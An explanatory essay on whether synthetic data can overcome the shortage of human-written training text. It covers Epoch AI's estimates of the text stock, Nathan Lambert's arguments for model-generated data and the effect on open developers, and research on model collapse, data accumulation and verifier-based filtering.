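# Can synthetic data overcome the data wall? Nathan Lambert's reply to the exhaustion objection

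## How much human text there is and when it runs out

The data wall is the point at which developers can no longer scale up the training of language models because no new human-written text is left to add. When developers will reach it and whether it will stop them both matter for forecasts that extend the past decade's trend in AI progress. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in posts from 2023 and 2024 that the leading laboratories can generate the missing text with their own models. He was answering the objection that human text will run out, which rests on a count of how much text exists.

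A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It predicts text in pieces called tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word on average. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. Synthetic data is training data produced wholly or partly by an AI model, and developers can use it at either stage.

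The exhaustion objection is that the trend behind forecasts of rapid progress should slow within a few years, however many chips companies buy. Those forecasts mostly extrapolate from how models have improved as developers spent more computation on training them. But extra computation is of little use without more text for the larger models to learn from. Training sets have been growing two- to threefold a year, while the supply of human text grows by perhaps a few percent. At those rates, training sets would soon outgrow the supply, even if it is much larger than anyone thinks. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the best-known estimate, told Fortune (2024) that "there is a serious bottleneck here", and that scaling up had probably been the most important way of making models better.

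### Counting the stock

That estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The full paper, which has the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), explains the calculation. The group first posted it in 2022 and rewrote it in 2024.

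They first estimated the size of Google's index. They took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, looked up how many results Google reports for each, and worked back to a total of about 250 billion pages. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each input, has a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive of scraped pages behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion. The whole web, including what search engines cannot reach, may hold 3,100 trillion.

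Much of this text is low quality. In one experiment that the paper cites, researchers removed duplicates and obviously bad text from a web dataset, and models did best when the researchers then discarded half of what remained. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on.

The next adjustment raises the estimate, because developers can train a model on the same text more than once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in effective tokens, meaning the amount of new human text that would give the same performance as the data actually used. They found that repetition can make up for losing as much as 75% of the text, and that the maximum gain is a factor of between 3 and 15. Each further pass teaches the model less, and a factor of 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make, so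 Epoch capped the gain at 5. Its summary gives the range as 2 to 5.

With a middle value for each adjustment, 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 is about 306 trillion, close to the published figure. That figure is uncertain because two of the three numbers are judgments about what training can use.

Those judgments have already changed once. The 2022 version of the paper forecast that high-quality text would be fully used by 2024, according to Epoch's later account (Fortune reported the date as 2026). It assumed that good data was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which limited the stock to about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text can beat curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and the work on repetition raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. The estimate grew because people learned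 to use more of the existing text, which is some reason to expect it to change again.

Developers could look for more human text in private messages and on closed social platforms, which Villalobos and colleagues say might bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens. That would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half, and the text is split among rival companies, of doubtful quality and legally risky to use. They also estimated what paying people to write would produce and cost. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

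### From tokens to dates

The largest training sets of early 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had historically grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, going from 10 trillion tokens to the estimated stock of 300 trillion takes just under four years, which gives 2028, Epoch's median date for full use of the stock. The published forecast averages this trend with a second projection based on computing power, and its 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. The interval is narrow despite the uncertainty about the stock because growth is exponential, so a tenfold error in the stock estimate moves the date by only about two and a half years.

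The second projection depends on how developers divide computation between the size of the model and the amount of text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of arithmetic). Compute-optimal training is the division that gives the best result for a fixed C. According to the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, it means about 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N. Substituting N = D/20 gives

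C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D².

For D = 300 trillion tokens, the computation C is 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)², or about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch's figure is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP because it projects that the stock will grow to about 400 trillion tokens by 2028. Since C is proportional to the square of D, a hundredfold increase in computation requires only ten times as much text.

Developers often depart from this ratio by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal. The resulting model is somewhat worse than a compute-optimal one trained with the same computation, but it is cheaper to run, which matters to a company with millions of users. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about eleven times the Chinchilla ratio. If developers use k times the Chinchilla ratio, the formula becomes C = 0.3D²/k, so a given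 compute budget uses √k times as much text.

Epoch modelled a profit-maximising developer whose customers want quality and dislike high prices. The most profitable amount of overtraining ranged from almost none to a factor of 100, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. With fivefold overtraining, the stock of human text runs out in 2027, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With hundredfold overtraining, it should have run out in 2025. Hundredfold overtraining looks unlikely for the largest models because, as Villalobos and colleagues noted, the models that developers overtrain so heavily are mostly small.

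The opposite policy is to keep the dataset fixed and let the model grow, which Epoch calls undertraining. It works for a while. In the Chinchilla law, the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove is the sum of a term that shrinks with model size and a term that shrinks with data:

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

If D is fixed at 300 trillion tokens, increasing N can bring the first term close to zero but doesn't change the second. Epoch calculated that increasing N alone could add the equivalent of at most two orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. This would require two to three orders of magnitude more computation, and progress would slow over three to six years before levelling off.

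The plateau might arrive sooner than that. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on repeated passes over the same small sets of text. The penalty for having too little data grew with model size, whereas the Chinchilla formula assumes it is the same for all models. This makes it harder to substitute parameters for text. Better training recipes recovered some of the loss. A 257-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens had an error of 3.88 under the usual settings and 3.42 after the researchers retuned the training, chiefly by strengthening weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorising. Hiding random words in the input also helped, about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. But 300 trillion tokens is three million times as much as 100 million, so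 neither result is strong evidence of what would happen at that scale.

### What Epoch expects to happen at the wall

Epoch is not Lambert's opponent. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers did not yet understand synthetic data well, and that it had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. But they still listed it as one of three ways past the wall, along with learning from other kinds of data and getting more out of each token. Laboratories were then spending far less on data than on chips. Epoch reasoned that scarcity would reverse this, and concluded, "we expect such efforts to succeed."

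OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, not far from Epoch's estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. Models could therefore produce enough text, but it was unclear whether a model learns anything from such text outside the domains where someone can check it.

By September 2025 Epoch AI was more confident that a shortage of data would not stop scaling by 2030. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, still puts the stock of human text at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens and projects that frontier training runs will use all of it before 2030 on current trends, particularly with overtraining. It estimates that datasets are growing 2.7-fold a year, slightly faster than before. But images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves the abilities that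 people value, which is uncertain. Reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to work through problems, also needs very little human text. For DeepSeek's R1 model, Epoch AI cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems led to trillions of generated tokens. Epoch AI is unsure how broad or lasting the benefits of synthetic data will be, since a model may be unable to generate examples of abilities it lacks.

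The 2024 dates are still the ones people cite. In October 2026, *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, gave Epoch's range of 2026 to 2032.

### How much of the stock developers have used

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often disclose how many tokens they used for training. The table compares some of the larger recent figures, and one from August 2026, with Epoch's central estimate.

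| Model and developer | Released | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | about 40 trillion | 13% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | about 30.5 trillion | 10% |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 10% |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | November 2025 | 17 trillion | 6% |
| Motif 3 (Motif) | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |

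These totals include images and model-generated text as well as human text. About half of Kimi K2.5's tokens come from a mixture of images and text, and models generated more than 8 trillion of Trinity Large's 17 trillion. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the tokenizers it used for comparison.

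The shares look small partly because the 300 trillion figure already accounts for training on the same text more than once. Before that adjustment, Epoch's quality filter leaves between 50 and 200 trillion tokens of good web text. Forty trillion is between 20% and 80% of that.

Still, the disclosed datasets have fallen behind the trend. If datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in spring 2024, they would have reached about 75 trillion by early 2026, nearly twice the size of Llama 4 Scout's. Either a shift of effort from pretraining to reasoning training or a shortage of text worth adding would explain this. The largest datasets may also belong to companies that don't disclose them.

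The leading closed laboratories do not publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders infer it from computation. Villalobos and colleagues put GPT-4's training at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used the Chinchilla ratio to estimate about 13 trillion tokens. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same method gives about 58 trillion tokens for that model, a fifth of the central estimate of 300 trillion for the stock of human text, or about 130 trillion with fivefold overtraining. Using the whole stock would require roughly 27-fold overtraining. This inference is crude, since some of Astra's computation may have gone into reinforcement learning. Fortune (2025) reported Elon Musk's claim that human training data had already run out in 2024. Nothing in the disclosed figures supports that, unless he meant only the best text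 or only the text his own company could get.

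## Lambert's argument: labs can generate text, open developers lose out

Lambert made his case in three posts in his newsletter, Interconnects. In *Synthetic data*, from late 2023, he argued that models could supply the text that further scaling would need. In *We aren't running out of training data*, from May 2024, he added the amounts of money and data involved and a warning for open developers. *Frontiers in synthetic data*, from June 2024, is mostly about fine-tuning open models, but also explains how developers make generated data good enough to learn from. He did not name Epoch AI in any of them. In May he was answering news stories about labs running short of data, days before Epoch published its 2024 estimate.

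Lambert agreed that human text was getting scarce but disagreed about what follows from this. In 2023 he expected models of the GPT-5 generation to have trained on all the high-quality data on the internet, with YouTube and podcasts among the last sources. By May 2024 he thought that no large area of the web's text remained unscraped.

### How laboratories would get past the wall

Lambert's argument in the May post starts with capital spending by the big technology companies, which was at a record. He reasoned that executives would not take such a risk if a lack of data were about to block every way of improving models. This is weak evidence, because it shows only what executives believe, and they can be wrong. It doesn't even show much about their beliefs on text, since the same chips serve customers and run reinforcement learning, and would be useful if pretraining stalled. Insiders also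 disagreed. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, declared that "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more", a remark that Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) picked up from The Verge. The companies have kept spending, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, but this too is only evidence of what executives believe.

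Lambert next argued that models had only just become good enough to learn from. He later dated the change to GPT-4, writing in his 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that earlier models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not reliable enough to generate training data or supervise its production. The textbook is about post-training, where models write answers to prompts. Success there doesn't guarantee that generated text will also work as pretraining data.

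Lambert himself raised another objection in 2023. Some researchers did not expect generated data to advance the best current models, because it comes from the same distribution as those models. His first answer was that open models were far enough behind GPT-4 to gain a lot by copying it. His second was that GPT-4's text would probably help even GPT-5, because most of what a model generates is a new sequence of tokens and so adds more useful variety than bias. His standard for new pretraining data was the average Reddit comment.

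The second answer is weak, because a random string of letters is also new and a model learns nothing useful from it. Lambert's better point, in the same post, was that synthetic data can show a model an obscure fact several times when the original data contains it only once. That could help even if the generated text adds no information.

By 2024 Lambert had a fuller answer, which was to use computation to improve the data. A company with a huge cluster and too little text can use the spare capacity to generate data for its next model. It can also have the model attempt each task many times and keep only the best result, a method called best-of-N sampling. If a model solves a type of math problem in one attempt out of ten, it will get at least one right answer in twenty attempts 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). A verifier is anything that checks generated data before developers use it. If it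 can pick out the right answers, it supplies the new information that makes the resulting training set far more accurate than the model that wrote it.

In June Lambert expected the top laboratories to be doing this for mathematics and code. Filtering was also his reply to the worry that models trained on model output get steadily worse. As evidence that a student model can outperform its teacher, he quoted Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model, which found that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model". Nvidia saw this in post-training, where it used a separate scoring model to remove poor examples. The result shows that the effect is possible, but not that it extends to trillions of tokens of general text.

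In Lambert's scheme, laboratories would generate most of their data and pay humans to write examples where models "fail wildly". Human data would be the small final portion of what a system learns. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had long described reinforcement learning that way, calling it the cherry on the cake.

### The trillion-token estimate

Lambert put "1 trillion new tokens per day" in a heading of the May post. He started from 10 million ChatGPT queries a day and 1,000 tokens per answer, which gives 10 billion tokens, and assumed that companies would expand their capacity to run models a hundredfold. His starting figure was probably too low. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 125 billion tokens, so an eightfold increase would have been enough to reach 1 trillion.

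Lambert priced a trillion tokens from GPT-4o at about $7.5 million, using the half-price rate for customers who can wait for their results, and guessed that producing them would cost OpenAI at least $5 million. At a trillion tokens a day, matching Epoch's central estimate of the stock of human text, 300 trillion tokens, would take 300 days and cost about $2.25 billion at the customer's price. That is little more than 1% of the $180 to $190 billion that Google alone expected in capital expenditure, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* (May 2026).

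Volumes have since far exceeded Lambert's projection. TechRound reported in 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day, 250 times his assumption. At 1,000 tokens an answer, that is 2.5 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's service for developers was handling 6 billion tokens a minute by October 2025, or 8.6 trillion a day, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. On its *Q3 earnings call* that same month, Google reported more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. By May 2026, according to PC Gamer, Google's figure was 3.2 quadrillion a month, or roughly 105 trillion a day, which matches the estimated stock of human text every three days.

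These totals overstate what anyone could train on because they count all the tokens that models processed, including the documents and prompts they read. The Decoder also objected that Google's number mostly measures computing effort and is a poor measure of real usage. Even so, if only 1% of Google's May 2026 total were newly written text, that would be about a trillion tokens a day, so Lambert was right about the volume.

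Lambert cautioned that a large volume of text does not guarantee quality. His example was Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft models trained partly on "synthetic textbooks", which are textbook-style texts written by other models. He regarded it as a research project, at 3 to 14 billion parameters, of the kind he expected OpenAI and Google to run every month. Its "Achilles heel", he said, was that outsiders did not know how many tokens the method could reliably generate, or whether there would be enough to matter to the largest models. Chat logs have a similar problem, since a million requests for a polite email produce a lot of text with very little variety.

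### Why open developers would lose out

Lambert thought the data wall would hurt open developers, while OpenAI and Google would get over it easily. His employer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is one of these open developers and publishes its training data along with its models.

One reason was that platforms such as Reddit and Stack Overflow had changed their data policies and were selling access to text that developers used to scrape for free. Reddit's contracts reportedly brought in about $60 million a year, which Lambert compared to the full cost of a cluster of 2,000 to 5,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Google and OpenAI could pay that, but he expected smaller companies such as Cohere and Mistral to struggle.

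Yet he also called these deals "dumb". Reddit made up 3.4% of Dolma, Ai2's open training set, and new posts would take years to match the archive that everyone already had. At GPT-4o's batch price, $60 million would have bought 8 trillion generated tokens. He suspected that the buyers mainly wanted to avoid lawsuits and hinder poorer rivals, although he allowed that the text might help with current events or long conversations. This weakens his warning, because if the licensed text adds little, open developers lose little by going without it, and most of the pressure on them must come from something else.

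The other source was money for synthetic and human data. Lambert predicted in 2023 that big companies would spend $10 million or more on computation to generate a single pretraining-scale dataset, while their open competitors "spend $10 or so on an instruction dataset". In May 2024 he wrote that this still largely held. Human data was the most expensive kind, and open developers couldn't afford much of it or easily share it.

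The terms of service for closed models were a further obstacle, at least formally, because they generally forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs. In June 2024 Lambert thought this gave small developers an advantage, because Nvidia's lawyers would restrict it to permissively licensed models or its own, while small groups could train on outputs from GPT-4, Gemini and Claude without anyone seeming to object. Two years later, in *The distillation panic*, he wrote that the rule had gone largely unenforced, and that he knew of only one prominent case of a company losing access before the recent action against Chinese laboratories. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

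### What open developers went on to release

In May 2024, Lambert predicted that the large-scale sources of synthetic data he had described would either never reach the open community under permissive licences or take at least a year to do so. This appears to have held if he meant only the text that companies such as OpenAI generate or collect in-house.

Lambert's argument was too pessimistic about the data open developers would have. In December 2024, seven months after the post, Nvidia released Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, of which models had written 1.9 trillion. Hugging Face later released FinePhrase, a dataset of web pages rewritten by a small model, and the French company Pleias released SYNTH, which models generated largely from Wikipedia articles.

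Fine-tuning data grew even faster. Lambert's 2026 lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* lists open datasets ranging from about 10 million tokens for Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to 500 million for Ai2's Tülu 3 in 2024 and 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3 in 2025. Ai2's Olmo 3 had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens. Lambert recounted in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that Ai2 used millions of GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer and on donated cloud capacity to make its synthetic data. At a dollar or two an hour, the cost of that compute is much closer to his $10 million than to his $10. Ai2 could not have paid for it in cash, so the supply of open data depended on public grants and on a chip company with its own reasons to give data away.

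### Learning from other companies' models

Open developers have also relied on distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Lambert says that Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed models, and that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models relied on Chinese open-weight models for much of their post-training. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out the oddity that an American laboratory may lawfully distill China's Kimi, but distilling GPT or Claude would break their terms.

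In February 2026, the question of how much distillation helps became political when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lambert estimated that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That is at least seven times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doubted it was crucial to the Chinese labs' success.

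His main reason was that another model's outputs cannot replace the attempts a model makes itself during reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today* (2026), Lambert argued that distillation matters less as developers get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning. He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that researchers don't know why. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that distillation is a good way to start a model reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert opposes legal limits on distillation, so the conclusion suits him, but the point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on that position.

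Open developers' models haven't fallen further behind, as they should have if a shortage of data were holding them back. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same month as Lambert's warning, and SemiAnalysis found that the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched it by December 2024. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than it measured the previous October. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Brand, Lambert admitted that he had expected the cost of training to widen the gap and that it seemed to be doing the opposite. In *Amazon's Ergo Open Model, US-China Gap Check-In, Escalating Geopolitics* (December 2026), Lambert and Brand put the best Chinese open models four to six months behind. American ones had usually trailed by eight or nine months, though Amazon's new Ergo was only six behind.

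This tests the 2024 warning only indirectly, because the warning was about open data. Most of the companies that kept up publish their weights but keep their training data private, and they can afford to generate or buy that data. Developers who publish everything, as Ai2 does, are far fewer and have much less money.

### Where human data still matters

By 2026 Lambert considered it largely settled that strong models write better instruction data, the example answers used in fine-tuning, than most people can produce at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Models are also much cheaper. In his lecture, Lambert estimated that having a person judge which of two answers is better costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent.

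He thought the evidence was more mixed for these preference judgments. Academic studies find that models' judgments work about as well as people's, yet the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while a model's are consistent but can repeat the same error across the whole dataset. Some later studies got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. People also still have to write the benchmarks and establish the correct answers that developers measure everything else against.

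A frontier lab has no stronger model to copy, so the objection from 2023 applies again. The lecture covers one way around it, called self-distillation. When Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 coding model, a judge checked the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. Cursor then trained the model to respond the same way without the hint. As with best-of-N sampling, the model learns because information comes from outside its own output, in this case from a list of bugs.

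It is less clear whether Lambert was right in 2024 that human data would be the final piece, and the one open developers could least afford. When he and Florian Brand visited Chinese labs in April 2026, he was struck by how little outside data they seemed to use. If so, these companies had come within months of the frontier without buying much data. But Brand was not sure the labs had told them everything, and by July both were hearing that Chinese companies had begun to buy data and training environments.

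## The model-collapse objection and the filtering reply

Lambert's plan requires training models on text that other models generated. The usual objection is that this causes model collapse, the progressive loss of quality and variety when developers train successive generations of models on model output. The term dates from 2023 and became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in *Nature*. They worried mainly that AI text would fill the web and later developers would scrape it without knowing. The same mechanism could affect a laboratory that trains on generated text deliberately, but the laboratory knows which text is generated and can choose how much to use.

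### How the rare cases disappear

Even if a model learned the exact frequency of everything in its training data, information would still disappear when the next model trained on a finite sample of its output. A fact that appears in one document in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million documents. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero and no later generation can recover it. Rare facts tend to disappear first, so the distribution narrows from its tails. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in this idealised setting the models eventually produce only a single value. They also proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's curve, the curve's width shrinks to zero.

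Real models add other errors, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best fit. Each generation then trains on its predecessor's mistakes, so the mistakes compound.

To test this on language, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on the generated text. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times. They measured perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model's prediction is spread over, so lower is better.

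Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity in later generations rose by 20 to 28 points, to about 54 to 62, which is much worse than 34 but still far better than the untuned model. When they added a random 10% of the original text to each generation's training data, they saw "only minor degradation". They also trained this variant for ten passes instead of five, so the two results are not strictly comparable. In one sample, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

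Two choices probably made the damage worse. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so drops rare wording before sampling error has any effect. The researchers also filtered nothing out, so the text about jackrabbits would have gone into the next training set.

### What changes when developers keep the old data

In the harsher variant, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that real-world data accumulate, since nobody deletes the old web after training a model. Lambert cited this result in June 2024, two months after it appeared.

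The difference is easiest to see in linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. The first model fits T real data points in d dimensions, with noise of variance σ². It then labels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. If each batch replaces the last, the nth model's error on real data is

E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

Every generation adds the same amount of noise again. Statisticians already knew the first step. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, cite a 2020 result that an estimate made from a fitted model's output has twice the variance of one made from the real data. If developers keep every batch, including the real one, the error becomes

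E = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The ith batch makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit 1/i as much as it would if the batch were used alone, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total squared error stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, times the first model's, however many generations follow. If the first model's error is one unit, the tenth model's is 10 units if each batch replaces the last and about 1.55 if the batches accumulate. For the hundredth model the figures are 100 and 1.63, even though real data are only 1% of the accumulated pool.

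A larger dataset does not by itself limit the error. If the dataset grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output, the error follows 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same order when they pretrained small language models (9 to 126 million parameters) on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. The table lists the regression formulas alongside the group's results for the smallest model. Loss is the model's average prediction error, so lower is better.

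| What each new model trains on | Error of the tenth regression model (first model: 1) | Loss of the fourth language model (first model: 1.82) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed amount | 10 | 2.39 |
| Latest output only, growing amount | 2.93 | 2.18 |
| Original data and all later output | 1.55 | 1.74 |

Replacement did far more damage when the models generated text less randomly. The tenth model's loss was 2.91 at the usual setting, but 9.85 when the researchers made the models generate their most likely words more often. This supports the suspicion that beam search made the Nature result worse.

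With accumulation, the loss fell slightly, from 1.82 to 1.74. Extra training is a more likely cause than anything the model learned from the generated stories, since each model made one pass over a pool that kept growing. In a smaller version of the experiment, with a fifth of the stories, one pass over the original data gave a loss of 2.56. Accumulating data up to the fourth model lowered it to 2.28, but making three passes over the original stories alone lowered it further, to 1.99.

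Accumulation was also less successful with images. In a sequence of models trained on photographs of faces, error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### Harms that survive accumulation

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute as the pool grows. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore let the pool grow but trained each generation of models on a random subset of fixed size. In five settings, including language-model pretraining and fine-tuning, performance got worse slowly and usually levelled off. The results were worse than with full accumulation but better than when new data replaced the old. A laboratory that labels its data as human or synthetic can keep the human share as high as it likes, so random sampling is a pessimistic assumption for such a laboratory.

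Another of their experiments is more awkward for Lambert. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different mixtures of real examples and examples the model had generated. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand synthetic ones lowered the loss on real text. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it. Sometimes removing all the synthetic examples helped more than doubling the number of real ones.

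It isn't obvious which of these cases resembles the data wall, where a developer has a lot of text but less than its next model could use. A threshold of a thousand fine-tuning examples can't be converted into a number of pretraining tokens. The experiment also used unfiltered output from a small model, which is not what Lambert recommends.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached the most pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse*. They proved that mixing in real data does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that giving synthetic data less weight doesn't help unless the weighting removes almost all of its influence. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this research, puts the harmful synthetic share as low as 0.1%.

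This theory uses "collapse" differently, to mean that a model's error stops falling at some floor instead of continuing to fall as its training data grow. A simple average can have the same kind of floor. If 1% of measurements are too high by one unit, the average is too high by 0.01, and more measurements in the same proportions will never correct it. This is consistent with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because they showed only that error stays bounded, not that it keeps falling.

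The theorem assumes that the amount of data grows without limit and that the synthetic data come from a different distribution than the real data. With a finite dataset, a low error floor may be well below the error the model would have anyway. Dohmatob and colleagues also predicted that very large models, past the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly, would be more robust to the effect.

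Evidence from larger pretraining runs is less alarming. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) cites an experiment in which 1% synthetic data was enough to harm a 124-million-parameter model. In the paper's own tests, one round of training on rephrased web text mixed with natural text caused no such harm, though textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often raised the loss.

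Most of these results also measure how well a model predicts text like the original data, which is not quite what laboratories want. Human solutions to mathematics problems contain mistakes, so a set of checked, correct solutions deliberately differs from human text. A model trained on those solutions might predict web pages slightly less well but be much better at mathematics.

### What a filter adds

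In June 2024, Lambert used "Filtering prevents collapse" as the heading of a passage in Interconnects. He suggested that academic studies had a blind spot because they filtered too little, while the best industry papers relied heavily on filtering. His evidence didn't quite match the heading. The academic result he cited came from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who studied data accumulation and filtered nothing. He also noted that Meta had used Llama 2 to help build the classifiers that selected high-quality text for Llama 3, but this doesn't show that such classifiers prevent collapse when the text is synthetic.

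Recent theory better explains when Lambert's claim is true. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a verifier to the regression case. The verifier has its own estimate of the truth, which may be wrong, and accepts a generated point only if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. In a single round, filtering removes outlying points, which reduces random error, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. The model improves if enough generated points pass the filter and the reduction in random error outweighs the bias the verifier introduces.

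Over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's estimate. After k rounds,

(distance to the verifier's estimate)² ≤ ρ²ᵏ × (initial distance)² + noise,

where the distances are averages and ρ is a number below 1. The noise disappears if each round uses more and more accepted samples. With ρ = 0.8, for example, ten rounds would remove about 99% of the initial squared distance. A stricter verifier gets the model there faster but doesn't change where it ends up. If the verifier is unbiased, the model converges to the truth. If it is slightly biased, the model improves at first and then levels off or gets worse. A badly biased verifier makes the model worse than it was at the start, because the influence of the original data fades with every round.

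Yi and colleagues saw much the same in experiments. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds, keeping only the 10% of images that a verifier rated most realistic. The best version scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly, and with weaker verifiers the gains stopped early or reversed. In a second test, a small language model got better at summarising news articles over several rounds of filtering and then levelled off.

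In both tests the verifier had human data that the generator lacked. The strongest image verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator, and the summary verifier compared each attempt with a summary written by a person. So filtering passed information from existing human data to the model. A lab at the data wall has already trained its model on nearly all the human text it has, and a verifier trained on the same text has less to add, unless judging text is easier than writing it. By contrast, the result of running a program or checking a proof doesn't depend on how much human text is left.

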